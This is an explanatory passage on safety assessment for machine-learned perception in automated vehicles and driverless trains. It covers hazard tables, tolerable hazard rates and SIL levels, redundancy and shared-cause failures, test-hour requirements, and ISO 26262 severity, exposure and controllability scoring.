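Khlaaf's version of the domain also has no entries for weather, speed or type of road, which a vehicle assessor would put first, and "automotive and transportation" covers both an airport shuttle on its own guideway and a taxi in city traffic. Khlaaf encourages users to add categories and points out that a vehicle fit for a highway in clear weather may not be fit for city roads or bad weather. An inadequately specified operational design domain can itself be a source of hazards, and it is the first entry in the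 list in *AI Hazard Management*.

Khlaaf warns against using hazard analysis as the only technique, partly because a table can omit hazards. A table also only identifies risks, and reducing them takes rigorous development. For a learned component, that development has to include records of where the training data came from, since engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Some accidents arise from interactions between components that each work as specified, and a table with one source per row handles these poorly. For such cases, Khlaaf recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how a system's parts control one another, or a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

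### One missed pedestrian, four sources

The vehicle example is an easy test of the source field because someone can find and correct the faulty line of code. A learned detector is a harder test because it has no such line. It gives each candidate in an image a confidence score from 0 to 1 and reports a pedestrian only if the score reaches a threshold engineers set.

Suppose a person in clear view would score 0.90. Glare from low sun takes off 0.20, a shortage of similar training images 0.15, and labelling errors in the training data 0.10. That leaves 0.45. The threshold is 0.50, so the detector reports nothing. (The numbers are invented, and real effects would not simply add up.)

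| Single change | Result | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield the camera from glare | Score 0.65: reported | Sensor team |
| Collect more training images of this kind | Score 0.60: reported | Data team |
| Correct the labels | Score 0.55: reported | Labelling contractor |
| Lower the threshold to 0.40 | Score 0.45: reported | Engineers who tune the detector |

Any one of the four changes would have prevented the miss, so each identifies a correct cause. If the table has room for only one cause, the assessor's choice determines which team gets the work, and the other three teams may never learn of the problem. Giving each cause its own row would count the same miss four times. Separate rows suit a dirty lens and an overheated processor because either can blind the camera on its own.

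The threshold is the easiest of the four to change, but lowering it also makes the vehicle brake for more things that aren't people. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound for the threshold, so an assessor can at least check whether the setting is too strict.

Published tests give limited help in choosing among the sources because they tend to vary one condition at a time. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that detectors' miss rates rose by about 21 percentage points on average when something hid joints of the lower body, as a parked car does, but by only 5 points for joints of the head. This helps fill in the source column but doesn't show what happens when the half-hidden person is also standing in glare. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews studies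 that break down failures by conditions such as weather, calibration and distance. It proposes instead comparing two detectors object by object, one using a camera and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the lidar detects a person and the camera doesn't, the assessor can start by looking for a cause on the camera's side. The comparison can't reveal a cause that makes both detectors miss the same person.

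Labelling errors can be such a cause. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people recheck the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images, and found that at least 18 per cent were missing or inaccurate. The best automatic methods for finding these errors overlooked up to 66 per cent of them. In the dataset examined in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), missing labels were the most common error, with 17,371 cases, compared with 5,533 badly placed labels and 829 with the wrong class.

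Many of the people whom the KITTI recheck added are small in the image, which usually means they were far away. If labellers overlook distant pedestrians, the detector learns to treat them as background. An assessor could then enter "label error" and "too few examples of distant pedestrians" in separate rows without noticing that they are the same problem. Sensor faults can also be mistaken for label errors. Engineers interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described cameras and lidars that were out of sync during recording, so that the same object appeared in different places. If the assessor enters this as a label error, the company will pay for new labels while the sensors keep recording misaligned data.

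A hidden shared cause matters most when the mitigation is a second detector. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each detector's misses come from the same faulty labels and affect the same people, both fail about once in 200 encounters, which is fifty times as often. A row that listed glare as the only source and omitted the labels would lead readers to greatly overestimate the protection the second detector provides.

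The Department of Defense standard defines a causal factor as one or several mechanisms, and its preliminary hazard list includes the "causal factor(s)" of each hazard. An assessor could also record several sources per hazard in Khlaaf's table by giving each source a code, listing all the relevant codes in each row and sorting the table by code. If "L3, labels of distant people" appears in nine rows, correcting those labels is probably worth more than it seems from any single row.

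Missing labels also distort the measured hazard rate. Suppose a set of test images contains 1,000 pedestrians, but the labellers marked only 850. The detector misses 10 of the marked pedestrians and 60 of the 150 unmarked ones. The test counts only the marked pedestrians, so it gives a miss rate of 10 in 850, or 1.2 per cent, but the true rate is 70 in 1,000, or 7 per cent.

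## Estimating the hazard rate of obstacle detection on a driverless freight train

Railway standards express safety targets as failures per hour, and for the most critical functions they allow less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. In 2023, three computer scientists calculated that a driverless freight train could meet a target ten times looser with cameras alone, even if each of its learned detectors missed 4 obstacles in 100. Their design combines six detectors, and the calculation works only if the six hardly ever miss the same obstacle.

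### From a rate to a requirement

The tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate at which a railway safety target allows a hazard to occur, usually expressed per hour. EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, sorts these rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, in *WP6 State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*. The last column converts them to years between hazards for one train running day and night.

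| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | One hazard in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Levels 1 and 2 are for hazards that can injure people, and levels 3 and 4 are for hazards that can kill. The level also determines how much work the developers have to do. For example, the railway software standard recommends an analysis of the consequences of software errors at levels 1 and 2, and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4.

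To find which rate applies, a railway company follows the common safety method, which EU Regulation 402/2013 lays down for any change to the railway. The company first judges whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether the change can be monitored and reversed, and how it combines with earlier changes that were not judged significant. If the change is significant, the company defines the system, then lists and classifies its hazards. It must show that each hazard is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company must then demonstrate that the system meets the resulting safety requirements.

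*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains that none of the three principles suits a learned detector well. No accepted code of practice covers safety-critical machine learning. Driverless metros have a long record, but they are a poor comparison for a train on an open line because they run on protected track where obstacles seldom appear. A human driver would be a closer comparison, but researchers are still working out how well drivers detect obstacles. That leaves explicit estimation, for which the regulation sets two targets. A technical failure that can directly kill many people may happen at most 10⁻⁹ times an hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a failure that endangers only a very small number of people but can kill at least one.

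### Six detectors on one train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) estimates the hazard rate for a freight train at grade of automation 4 (GoA 4), where nobody on board can drive the train. The hazard is that the detection system reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The paper sets the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. It calls this the SIL 3 figure, which is correct as long as the actual rate stays below 10⁻⁷, since a target of exactly 10⁻⁷ falls in the SIL 2 band. The paper limits the train's speed to 120 km/h because it found no reliable published error figures for camera detection on faster trains.

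The basic unit of the design is a module with two detection channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel runs conventional image processing, which follows rules that programmers wrote, and the other runs a neural network. A voting component compares the two results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels report one at different distances, it reports the shorter distance. The module therefore misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it or the voting component fails.

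In the first of their five steps, Gleirscher and colleagues draw a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of faults that could make one module miss an obstacle. They assume that developers build all the software to level 4 and that it then contains no dangerous errors. This assumption avoids the old argument that nobody can quantify software failure rates. The remaining faults are hardware failures and the failure of a working channel to recognise an obstacle.

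The second step estimates how often a channel fails to recognise an obstacle. Demonstrating a very low error rate by showing the channel obstacles and counting its misses would take too many images. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹³ images for an error rate of 10⁻¹². They propose instead to sort the images that the channel recognises into classes. For the neural network, two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. For the conventional channel, a class contains the images that take the same path through the program.

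The test then resembles collecting picture cards. Someone who buys random cards from a set of ten equally common ones needs about 29 purchases on average to get them all. If the cards have unequal probabilities pᵢ, the average number of purchases is:

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

Engineers draw random obstacle images from a large database until every known class has appeared at least once, and they repeat this process many times. They then suppose that there is one more class, of obstacles the network can't recognise, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly have produced an example. If no such image appears in that many draws, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

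This procedure shows engineers more about what the network has learned than a count of misses does, but it still requires large samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing an unknown class at least once, engineers need about 3/p images, where p is the share of images that belong to it. That is 75 images for a class that makes up 4 per cent of the database and 3 million for one that makes up a millionth. Drawing more images will not reveal a type of obstacle that is missing from the database.

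The third step tests whether the two channels make their mistakes independently. The fourth puts the module into a Markov model, a list of the states the module can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Each state records how far each channel has got (sensing, recognising, communicating or voting), what data it holds and whether the module has raised an error. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of ending in a dangerous state. Gleirscher and colleagues left the two channels' error rates as unknowns, so the result is a formula into which an assessor can put better values later. Sensor and voting faults turned out to contribute almost nothing. The chance that a module misses an obstacle is practically the product of the two channels' error rates:

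0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

The 4 per cent is an assumption. They read the published reports as showing that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2 per cent. They also assume that an obstacle, or a badly degraded image, occurs twice in 24 hours. A single module would then miss an obstacle 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or about once in 10 months, which is far above the target. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own factors, but this slip doesn't affect the final result.)

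The fifth step therefore combines three modules. A second voting component brakes the train as soon as the three disagree, so the system fails only if all three modules miss the same obstacle:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the target. It would even satisfy the 10⁻⁹ limit for accidents that kill many people, such as the train hitting a bus on a level crossing. The individual channels don't need to be very reliable, because even if each of the six missed 1 obstacle in 10, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, which still meets the target.

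The hourly rate would be ten times higher on a line with 20 obstacles a day than on a line with two, so in a six-column table that rate already includes exposure.

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate misses but not false alarms. In their design, any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each raised a false alarm once in 60 hours (an invented figure), the train would brake unnecessarily about every 10 hours. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such systems, so an operator would want the table to include false alarms as a separate hazard.

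### When the detectors miss the same obstacle

Multiplying the error rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. In the earlier example of two pedestrian detectors with the same faulty labels, the shared cause made joint misses fifty times as frequent. The effect is much larger with three modules. Suppose that a certain share of each module's misses are obstacles that all three miss, and that the rest are independent. With the freight study's other numbers, the system's rate is then as follows.

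| Share of each module's misses common to all three | Rate per hour | Compared with the 10⁻⁷ target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Slightly too high |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times too high |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times too high |

The design meets its target only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 of each module's misses are shared by all three modules. This means the system can miss at most about 1 in 800,000 obstacles. A type of obstacle that none of the six channels recognises, such as a person lying between the rails under a grey blanket, would by itself put the system over this limit if it made up more than about 1 in 800,000 of all obstacles.

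Gleirscher and colleagues examine whether the two channels within a module fail independently. Separate cameras, boards and power supplies keep one hardware fault from disabling both channels. Bad weather affects both cameras at once, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images show no shapes (fog) or only noise (snow or a sandstorm) and to stop the train. The two programs could still analyse images in a similar way. To test for this, engineers identify the pixels each channel relied on for its result, record them over many images, and apply a chi-square test, a standard check on whether two sets of data are related. If the test shows a relation, they retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

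This test is weaker than the calculation requires, because it compares the pixels the channels use, whereas the formula depends on whether they miss the same obstacles. Two good detectors should both rely on the part of the image that shows the obstacle, so their pixels may be related even if their mistakes are not. Conversely, one channel might look for a person's outline and the other for colour, and both could miss somebody in dark clothes at dusk. Dusk wouldn't trigger the weather check either, because the camera still delivers an ordinary-looking image. A chi-square test may also find no relation because it had too few images, and here a relation in one miss out of a thousand is enough to matter.

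The test also compares only the two channels within a module. Six channels form 15 pairs, and only three of these are within a module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume the other twelve pairs are independent, provided the modules are trained differently and use different image recognition software.

That condition may be hard to meet on the railway. Europe's Rail's *Complete Data Annotation* (2025), a report from the EU's rail research partnership, describes a shortage of high-quality, representative and standardised datasets for training and testing these systems. If three suppliers train their networks on the same few collections of images, the networks may well share the same gaps. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar to lower the rate further, which would help because these sensors don't rely on light in the same way as a camera. A different type of sensor seems almost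 necessary, because the camera design can tolerate so little dependence.

EN 50129 is stricter on this point than the study. It lets designers claim the benefit of redundancy only for random hardware faults, which affect separate devices at different times. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore acknowledge that current European railway standards can't be the sole basis for certifying their detector. They propose to use UL 4600 instead, an American safety standard for autonomous products that accounts for failures from imperfect training.

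### How many hours of testing?

An operator could try to avoid the argument about independence by testing the complete system. If a hazard occurs at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ once this probability has fallen to 0.05, which gives:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours without a failure | One train running non-stop |
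|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.8 billion | 1 million years |

A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the engineers would need over 50% more test time. A thousand trains would reach 300 million hours in 34 years, but they would all have to run the same detector, so any flaw in it would be present in the whole fleet.

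Actual trials fall far short of these figures. Between June and September 2025, the Dutch railway company NS and its partners ran a passenger train without human control or passengers between Hengelo and Enschede. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 such runs covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather, with a safety driver on board. Even if the system had detected every obstacle in that time, the operator could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it missed fewer than one every 3 hours or so. The trial achieved its aim, which was to find out whether the whole chain of functions works on a real line rather than to measure a hazard rate.

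Engineers learn nothing about the detector from most operating hours because the track is empty. At two obstacles a day, 30 million hours contain only 2.5 million obstacles that test the system. Engineers can save time by staging obstacles or using recorded images, but the images have to be different enough to count as separate tests. A hundred frames of the same cow are close to a single test. The staged obstacles must also resemble those that trains meet, with each type occurring in similar proportions.

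The formula also assumes a constant rate, which requires the same detector in the same conditions. Retraining changes the network's parameters, and nobody can tell from the code which results will change. A network retrained on snow scenes may recognise people better in snow but worse in tunnels. The hours that the old version ran without a failure are then evidence only about that version. Developers are also most likely to retrain after a miss, so the count of hours tends to restart when people most want to know the rate. Gleirscher and colleagues repeat their statistical tests after every retraining for this reason.

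Under the common safety method, the railway company decides by expert judgement whether a retrained network is a significant change. A developer who releases a small update every month could judge each one insignificant, and the criterion about earlier changes is meant to catch such a series. But the criterion sets no threshold, so the company must decide how many small updates amount to a new detector.

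A new route or season can make the count unreliable even if the software is unchanged. Suppose a fleet has run 30 million hours without a miss, but only 1 per cent of them in snow. From those 300,000 hours, we can conclude only that the rate in snow is below 10⁻⁵. If the operator moves the trains to a northern line where half of all hours are snowy, we can conclude only that the overall rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times the target. When a company compares its system with an existing one, the regulation requires the existing system to have been in use under similar operational and environmental conditions (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*).

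### A target per obstacle

The German research project safe.trAIn, which worked on driverless regional trains, abandoned the hourly rate for its detector. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote by the Siemens engineer Marc Zeller, gives the target as a probability of failure on demand of about 1 per cent. In other words, the system may miss 1 in 100 of the obstacles it should detect. The reason is that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The project measures the figure as 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles in a set of test scenarios that the detector finds:

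recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)

Engineers can test this target in practice. Detecting about 300 independent obstacles without a miss would demonstrate it at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 2.5 million for the hourly target. But this target is much more lenient. At the freight study's rate of two obstacles a day, a 1 per cent miss rate means 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ missed obstacles an hour, more than 8,000 times the study's limit. The two targets would be equivalent only on a line where a train met an obstacle once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of non-stop running. A railway that adopts the 1 per cent figure should state how many obstacles it expects, because the number of people at risk depends on both the miss rate and the number of obstacles.

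The project justifies 1 per cent by arguing that the system should be as good overall as a human driver. How well drivers perform is still disputed. Thomas and Conrad mention an assumed human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which they consider simplistic, though it happens to be close to the 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ above. Accident data suggest a much lower standard. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of two years of accidents in one European region, in which drivers could avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility and only 12 per cent in all conditions. These figures don't give a driver's miss rate, since a driver may see a car on the track in good time and still be unable to stop.

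Tagiew and Balaji also published the results of simulator experiments in which 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. The dataset has 711 reaction times at 40, 100 and 160 km/h. Neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, so they can't be used to calculate a human miss rate. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving the rate from the raw data or from further experiments.

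The design of safe.trAIn dealt with shared failures more convincingly than the freight study did. It combines cameras with lidar and a digital map, and learned detectors with conventional ones, so that the data reach the final decision by different routes. A monitor checks for objects outside the conditions the system was built for, and in one test it flagged a shopping trolley on the track. The project also found that one of its networks gave identical scores to "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail", which the researchers took as a sign that it was responding to something common to both scenes. Several networks that rely on the same context could all fail when it is missing, even if they were trained differently.

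*Safe.trAIn*, an account by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led the work on the safety argument, also reports that the project's method for describing a rail system's operational design domain became a published German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. The specification gives assessors a standard way to record the weather and infrastructure to which a miss rate applies. The account also reports that the German inspection bodies known as TÜVs prepared a conceptual assessment of the safety approach, which does not amount to approving a train.

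### The rest of the train

A detected obstacle is harmless only if the rest of the train responds correctly. The Dutch trial was part of R2DATO, a European research project on automated trains, whose safety team analysed the other on-board functions. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste and Viacava (2025) cover the module that drives the train, the one that makes decisions in place of the driver, and the one that stores and exchanges data. For every function, they ask what happens if it acts when it shouldn't, fails to act, acts too early or too late, or acts wrongly. The worst resulting accident determines an initial tolerable rate, which they raise if something outside the three modules, such as the automatic train protection that prevents speeding, would stop the failure from causing harm.

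Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong command could kill many passengers, so the initial allowed rate is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an independent protection system stops 99 out of 100 such commands, the function may fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour without making passengers less safe. The final rates in the analysis allow at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for starting to open the doors, 10⁻⁷ for choosing how to react to an incident, and 10⁻⁵ for monitoring the fire alarm. The designers had assumed that the driving module would need only "basic integrity", the lowest category, below SIL 1. Foreste and Viacava could not confirm this and call for design changes or additional safeguards.

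Like the freight study, the analysis depends on independence. It assumes that the safeguards never fail for the same reason as the functions they protect. Some of the safeguards also rely on a driver. On today's trains, if a passenger pulls the alarm and the driver doesn't acknowledge it within 10 seconds, the brakes come on. On a driverless train, this could stop a burning carriage in a tunnel.

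The analysis excludes perception, which another part of the project was to cover. Foreste and Viacava warn that perception and reaction are hard to separate, since the train must both detect the obstacle and react properly to avoid a collision. A failure of either can lead to an accident, so their hazard rates are added together. If the detector and the reaction function each just meet 10⁻⁷, the combined rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

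Detection distance matters as well. In the Dutch trial's static tests, in daylight and good visibility, the cameras detected people at 50 to 70 metres. A freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² (an assumed value) needs about 1,100 metres to stop from 120 km/h. If it detects a person 60 metres ahead and brakes at once, it hits them at 117 km/h. The freight study defines the hazard as a false report of "no obstacle", so it would count this as a successful detection. To stop within 60 metres, the train could travel at no more than 28 km/h. Human drivers can't stop in time from 120 km/h either. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji list, drivers saw a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. An assessor who copied 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ into a risk table as the rate of collisions would be wrong by a wide margin, so the row needs to define a detection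 as one that comes early enough for the train to stop.

Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, propose to handle such questions in one process. Railway engineers already use the same procedure for safety, reliability and maintainability by adjusting the definition of "risk", and Ladj and Boussif want to extend that definition to hazards specific to AI. They distinguish four levels: the organisation, the application, the AI component and the AI model. For a freight train, the application is obstacle detection on a particular railway, the component is the recognition system with its sensors, and the model is the neural network. Engineers would identify hazards at the application level and derive requirements for the component and the model.

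In these terms, the freight study's formula connects the model-level error rate of 4 per cent to the application-level target of 10⁻⁷, and the assumption of independence applies at the component level, between the two. Ladj and Boussif name obstacle detection as a candidate for their framework but have not yet applied it to a real system. They also leave open which criteria should decide whether an AI risk is acceptable.

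## Scoring exposure and controllability for automated road vehicles

The freight train study compared an estimated failure rate with a target, but carmakers leave the failure rate out when they first rate a hazard. Under ISO 26262, assessors score how bad the harm could be (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure) and how well people could avert the harm (controllability). These scores determine how strictly engineers must develop the system. Exposure and controllability become hard to score when nobody is driving.

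### Three scores and one level

The procedure is called hazard analysis and risk assessment. Assessors pair a malfunction, such as a loss of braking, with a driving situation, such as approaching a crossing. Each pair is a hazardous event and gets its own row, with a class for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Exposure here refers to the situation, not to the people within reach of the hazard. *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues, 2022), written for the EU truck project ENSEMBLE, uses the classes below, which come from the standard.

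| Class | Severity | Exposure by frequency | Exposure by share of operating time | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | No figure | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | No figure | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Below 1% | At least 90% can |
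| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Once a month or more for the average driver | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | Above 10% | – |

The severity classes also have a numerical threshold. An event is rated S3 if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing critical or unsurvivable injuries, so a crash that kills one victim in eight gets the same score as one that kills everyone.

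The three classes give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The standard uses a table for this step, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes adding the class numbers as a shortcut that gives the same results. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums give QM (quality management), which is below A, and an event with a zero in any column gets no level.

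Adding the classes in this table has a rough justification, although adding ranks is usually a mistake. Most steps in exposure by time and in controllability are about a factor of ten, so adding the classes resembles adding logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. Severity has no such step, so it is a value judgement to treat the move from a survivable injury to a probable death as equivalent to a tenfold increase in exposure, as the table does.

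Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, and they write out the calculation behind the classes. For a sudden event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road:

injuries per hour = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λₛ is how often the situation arises per hour, p_b the chance that the vehicle then behaves wrongly, p_c the chance that a collision follows, and p_i the chance that the collision injures someone. Exposure represents λₛ, controllability p_c and severity p_i. The hazard rate per demand, p_b, has no class because it is the quantity developers have to make small enough. Suppose a pedestrian steps out once every 10 hours, the vehicle hits half of the pedestrians it fails to detect, and one in five of those hit is severely injured. If the developer allows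 10⁻⁸ severe injuries an hour, p_b can be at most 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), or one missed detection per million pedestrians who step out.

For a task that the vehicle performs continuously, such as following a truck, the first two factors become the share of time spent in the situation and the failure rate per hour. The assessor therefore has to choose the matching exposure column. If pedestrians step out five times an hour for 3 seconds each, the situation occurs on almost every drive (E4) but takes up 0.4 per cent of the time (E2). With S3 and C3, E4 gives D and E2 gives B. Frequency is the right measure here because a pedestrian stepping out is a sudden demand on the system.

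### Taking the driver out of the truck

ENSEMBLE studied platoons, in which trucks of different makes follow each other closely under electronic control. In the simpler version, a support function keeps the distance and a driver in every truck remains responsible. Pezzano and colleagues analysed 43 combinations of malfunction and situation for this version and rated only two above QM. In both, the last truck brakes at 3.5 m/s² for no reason while travelling at 90 km/h, and a vehicle from outside the platoon runs into it.

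| | Vehicle 1 second or more behind | Vehicle less than 1 second behind |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E3 |
| Braking needed to avoid the crash | 4.2 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Controllability | C1 | C1 |
| Level | B | A |

The analysis gives the following driver 1.55 seconds to react and bases the controllability class on how hard they must then brake. The class is C0 for deceleration up to 3 m/s², C1 up to 5 m/s², C2 up to 8 m/s² and C3 above that.

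The analysis used a more lenient scale for the platoon's own drivers because it was meant to make a public demonstration safe, and those drivers were trained experts on a three-hour run. If they could avoid a crash by braking at less than 8 m/s² after a delay of 1.8 seconds, the event was C0 and needed no level. An event that requires braking at 7 m/s² would therefore be C0 for a test driver, but on the scale for outside drivers it would be C2 and, with S3 and E4, level C. We can therefore infer little from the count of two about a platoon with ordinary drivers.

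In the autonomous version, only the first truck has a responsible driver, and the gap can shrink to 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres at 90 km/h. The analysis covered 208 combinations and produced 16 safety goals, the top-level requirements that developers must meet. Ten are level D, four B and two A. Part of the increase comes from a longer list of functions, which now includes steering and perception. The assumptions about control also changed, and nobody in the following trucks counts as a fallback. For example, a hazard rated S3, E4 and C1 is level B, but changing C1 to C3 raises it to level D. ENSEMBLE did not build this version, so these ratings describe a concept.

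### Slow vans and restricted areas

A depot for delivery vans is a simpler setting, and its operator can change the speed and access rules. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a depot where vans drive themselves between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks. Lidars and cameras around the depot track vehicles and people, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has its own radar and camera, which trigger its emergency brake when they detect a nearby obstacle.

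The analysis takes each function and applies four guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. This produces eight hazards:

- the van's own obstacle detection fails
- its brakes fail
- it accelerates unintentionally
- it loses radio contact with the depot
- radio contact is intermittent, so path updates arrive late
- the depot's sensors go blind
- the depot predicts movements wrongly
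- the emergency stop is unavailable

All eight end in a collision with a pedestrian, the only asset in the table.

There are two speed modes. At nominal speed, below 10 mph, a van can stop within 10 metres. High speed is 10 to 25 mph. In a controlled area, the operator restricts people's access to the zones where vans move, and in an uncontrolled area people walk freely. Pandey and colleagues publish levels for the safety goals rather than for each hazard, and for three of the four combinations of speed and area:

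| Safety goal | Nominal speed, controlled | High speed, controlled | High speed, uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles itself | QM | QM | B |
| Brakes stop the van | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay limited | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

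The missing combination, slow vans among people walking freely, may be the one that many depots would want first.

The goal that addresses blind depot sensors is level C at high speed in an uncontrolled area, A once the operator restricts access, and QM once the vans also slow down. The study doesn't give the classes behind these levels, but the sums limit the possibilities. Level C is a sum of 9 and severity is S3, so exposure and controllability must be E4 and C2, or E3 and C3. Restricting access lowers the sum to 7. If a van at the same speed is just as dangerous and just as hard to dodge, exposure must have fallen by two classes. A two-class fall is also the only one that reproduces the change in the other five goals.

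If exposure started at E4 and the assessors measured it by time, "controlled" has to mean that people are near moving vans for less than 1 per cent of operating time, compared with more than 10 per cent before. A painted line that workers step over all day wouldn't achieve this.

The slower mode depends on the speed limiter, which is presumably why that goal stays at A even there. It also depends on what a van does when it loses contact. Pandey and colleagues let it continue for up to 3 seconds, reasoning that at 15 mph it stays within the 10-metre range of its own sensors, but at that speed it travels 20 metres in 3 seconds.

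### Who can still avert the harm?

In a car with a driver, many perception failures are rated below the strict levels because the driver can easily control them. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver cannot control extreme steering even with both hands on the wheel, so a level D limiter has to prevent it, but the limiter is simple and needs no camera. If the system misreads the lane markings and the car drifts gently, the driver can correct it. This drift is rated C1 and usually QM, and the developer might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can verify. In a driverless car, nobody corrects the drift, so the camera and the software that interprets its images have to meet the strict requirement.

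Assessors then have to decide whose reactions to score. Pezzano and colleagues define controllability as the ability to avoid harm through timely reactions of "the persons involved", which includes people outside the vehicle. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) scored the reactions of surrounding traffic in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, whose procedure the depot study follows. Their vehicle drives along a motorway's hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h to shield road works. They rated obstacle detection as only QM because people can generally avoid something so slow. This is reasonable for a worker who sees the vehicle coming but much less so for one kneeling with their back to it. Stolte and colleagues also say that controllability is generally very low for driverless vehicles with passengers, who can do little from their seats.

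Some assessors count the vehicle's own backup systems as controllability, which can make the reasoning circular. Pandey and colleagues explain that the first two depot goals reach only level B because the van's emergency brake provides some control. But the first goal concerns the obstacle detection that triggers this brake, so the brake would get no signal if detection failed. The second goal concerns the brakes themselves. Scoring controllability one class worse would raise both goals to level C.

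Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose assessing backups explicitly. They quote a definition of controllability that mentions only the driver, and supplement it with two measures. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's next move. Transferability is how well the vehicle can hand over to a backup and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. Transferability classes run from T0, where the backup takes over without interruption, to T3, where no workable backup exists.

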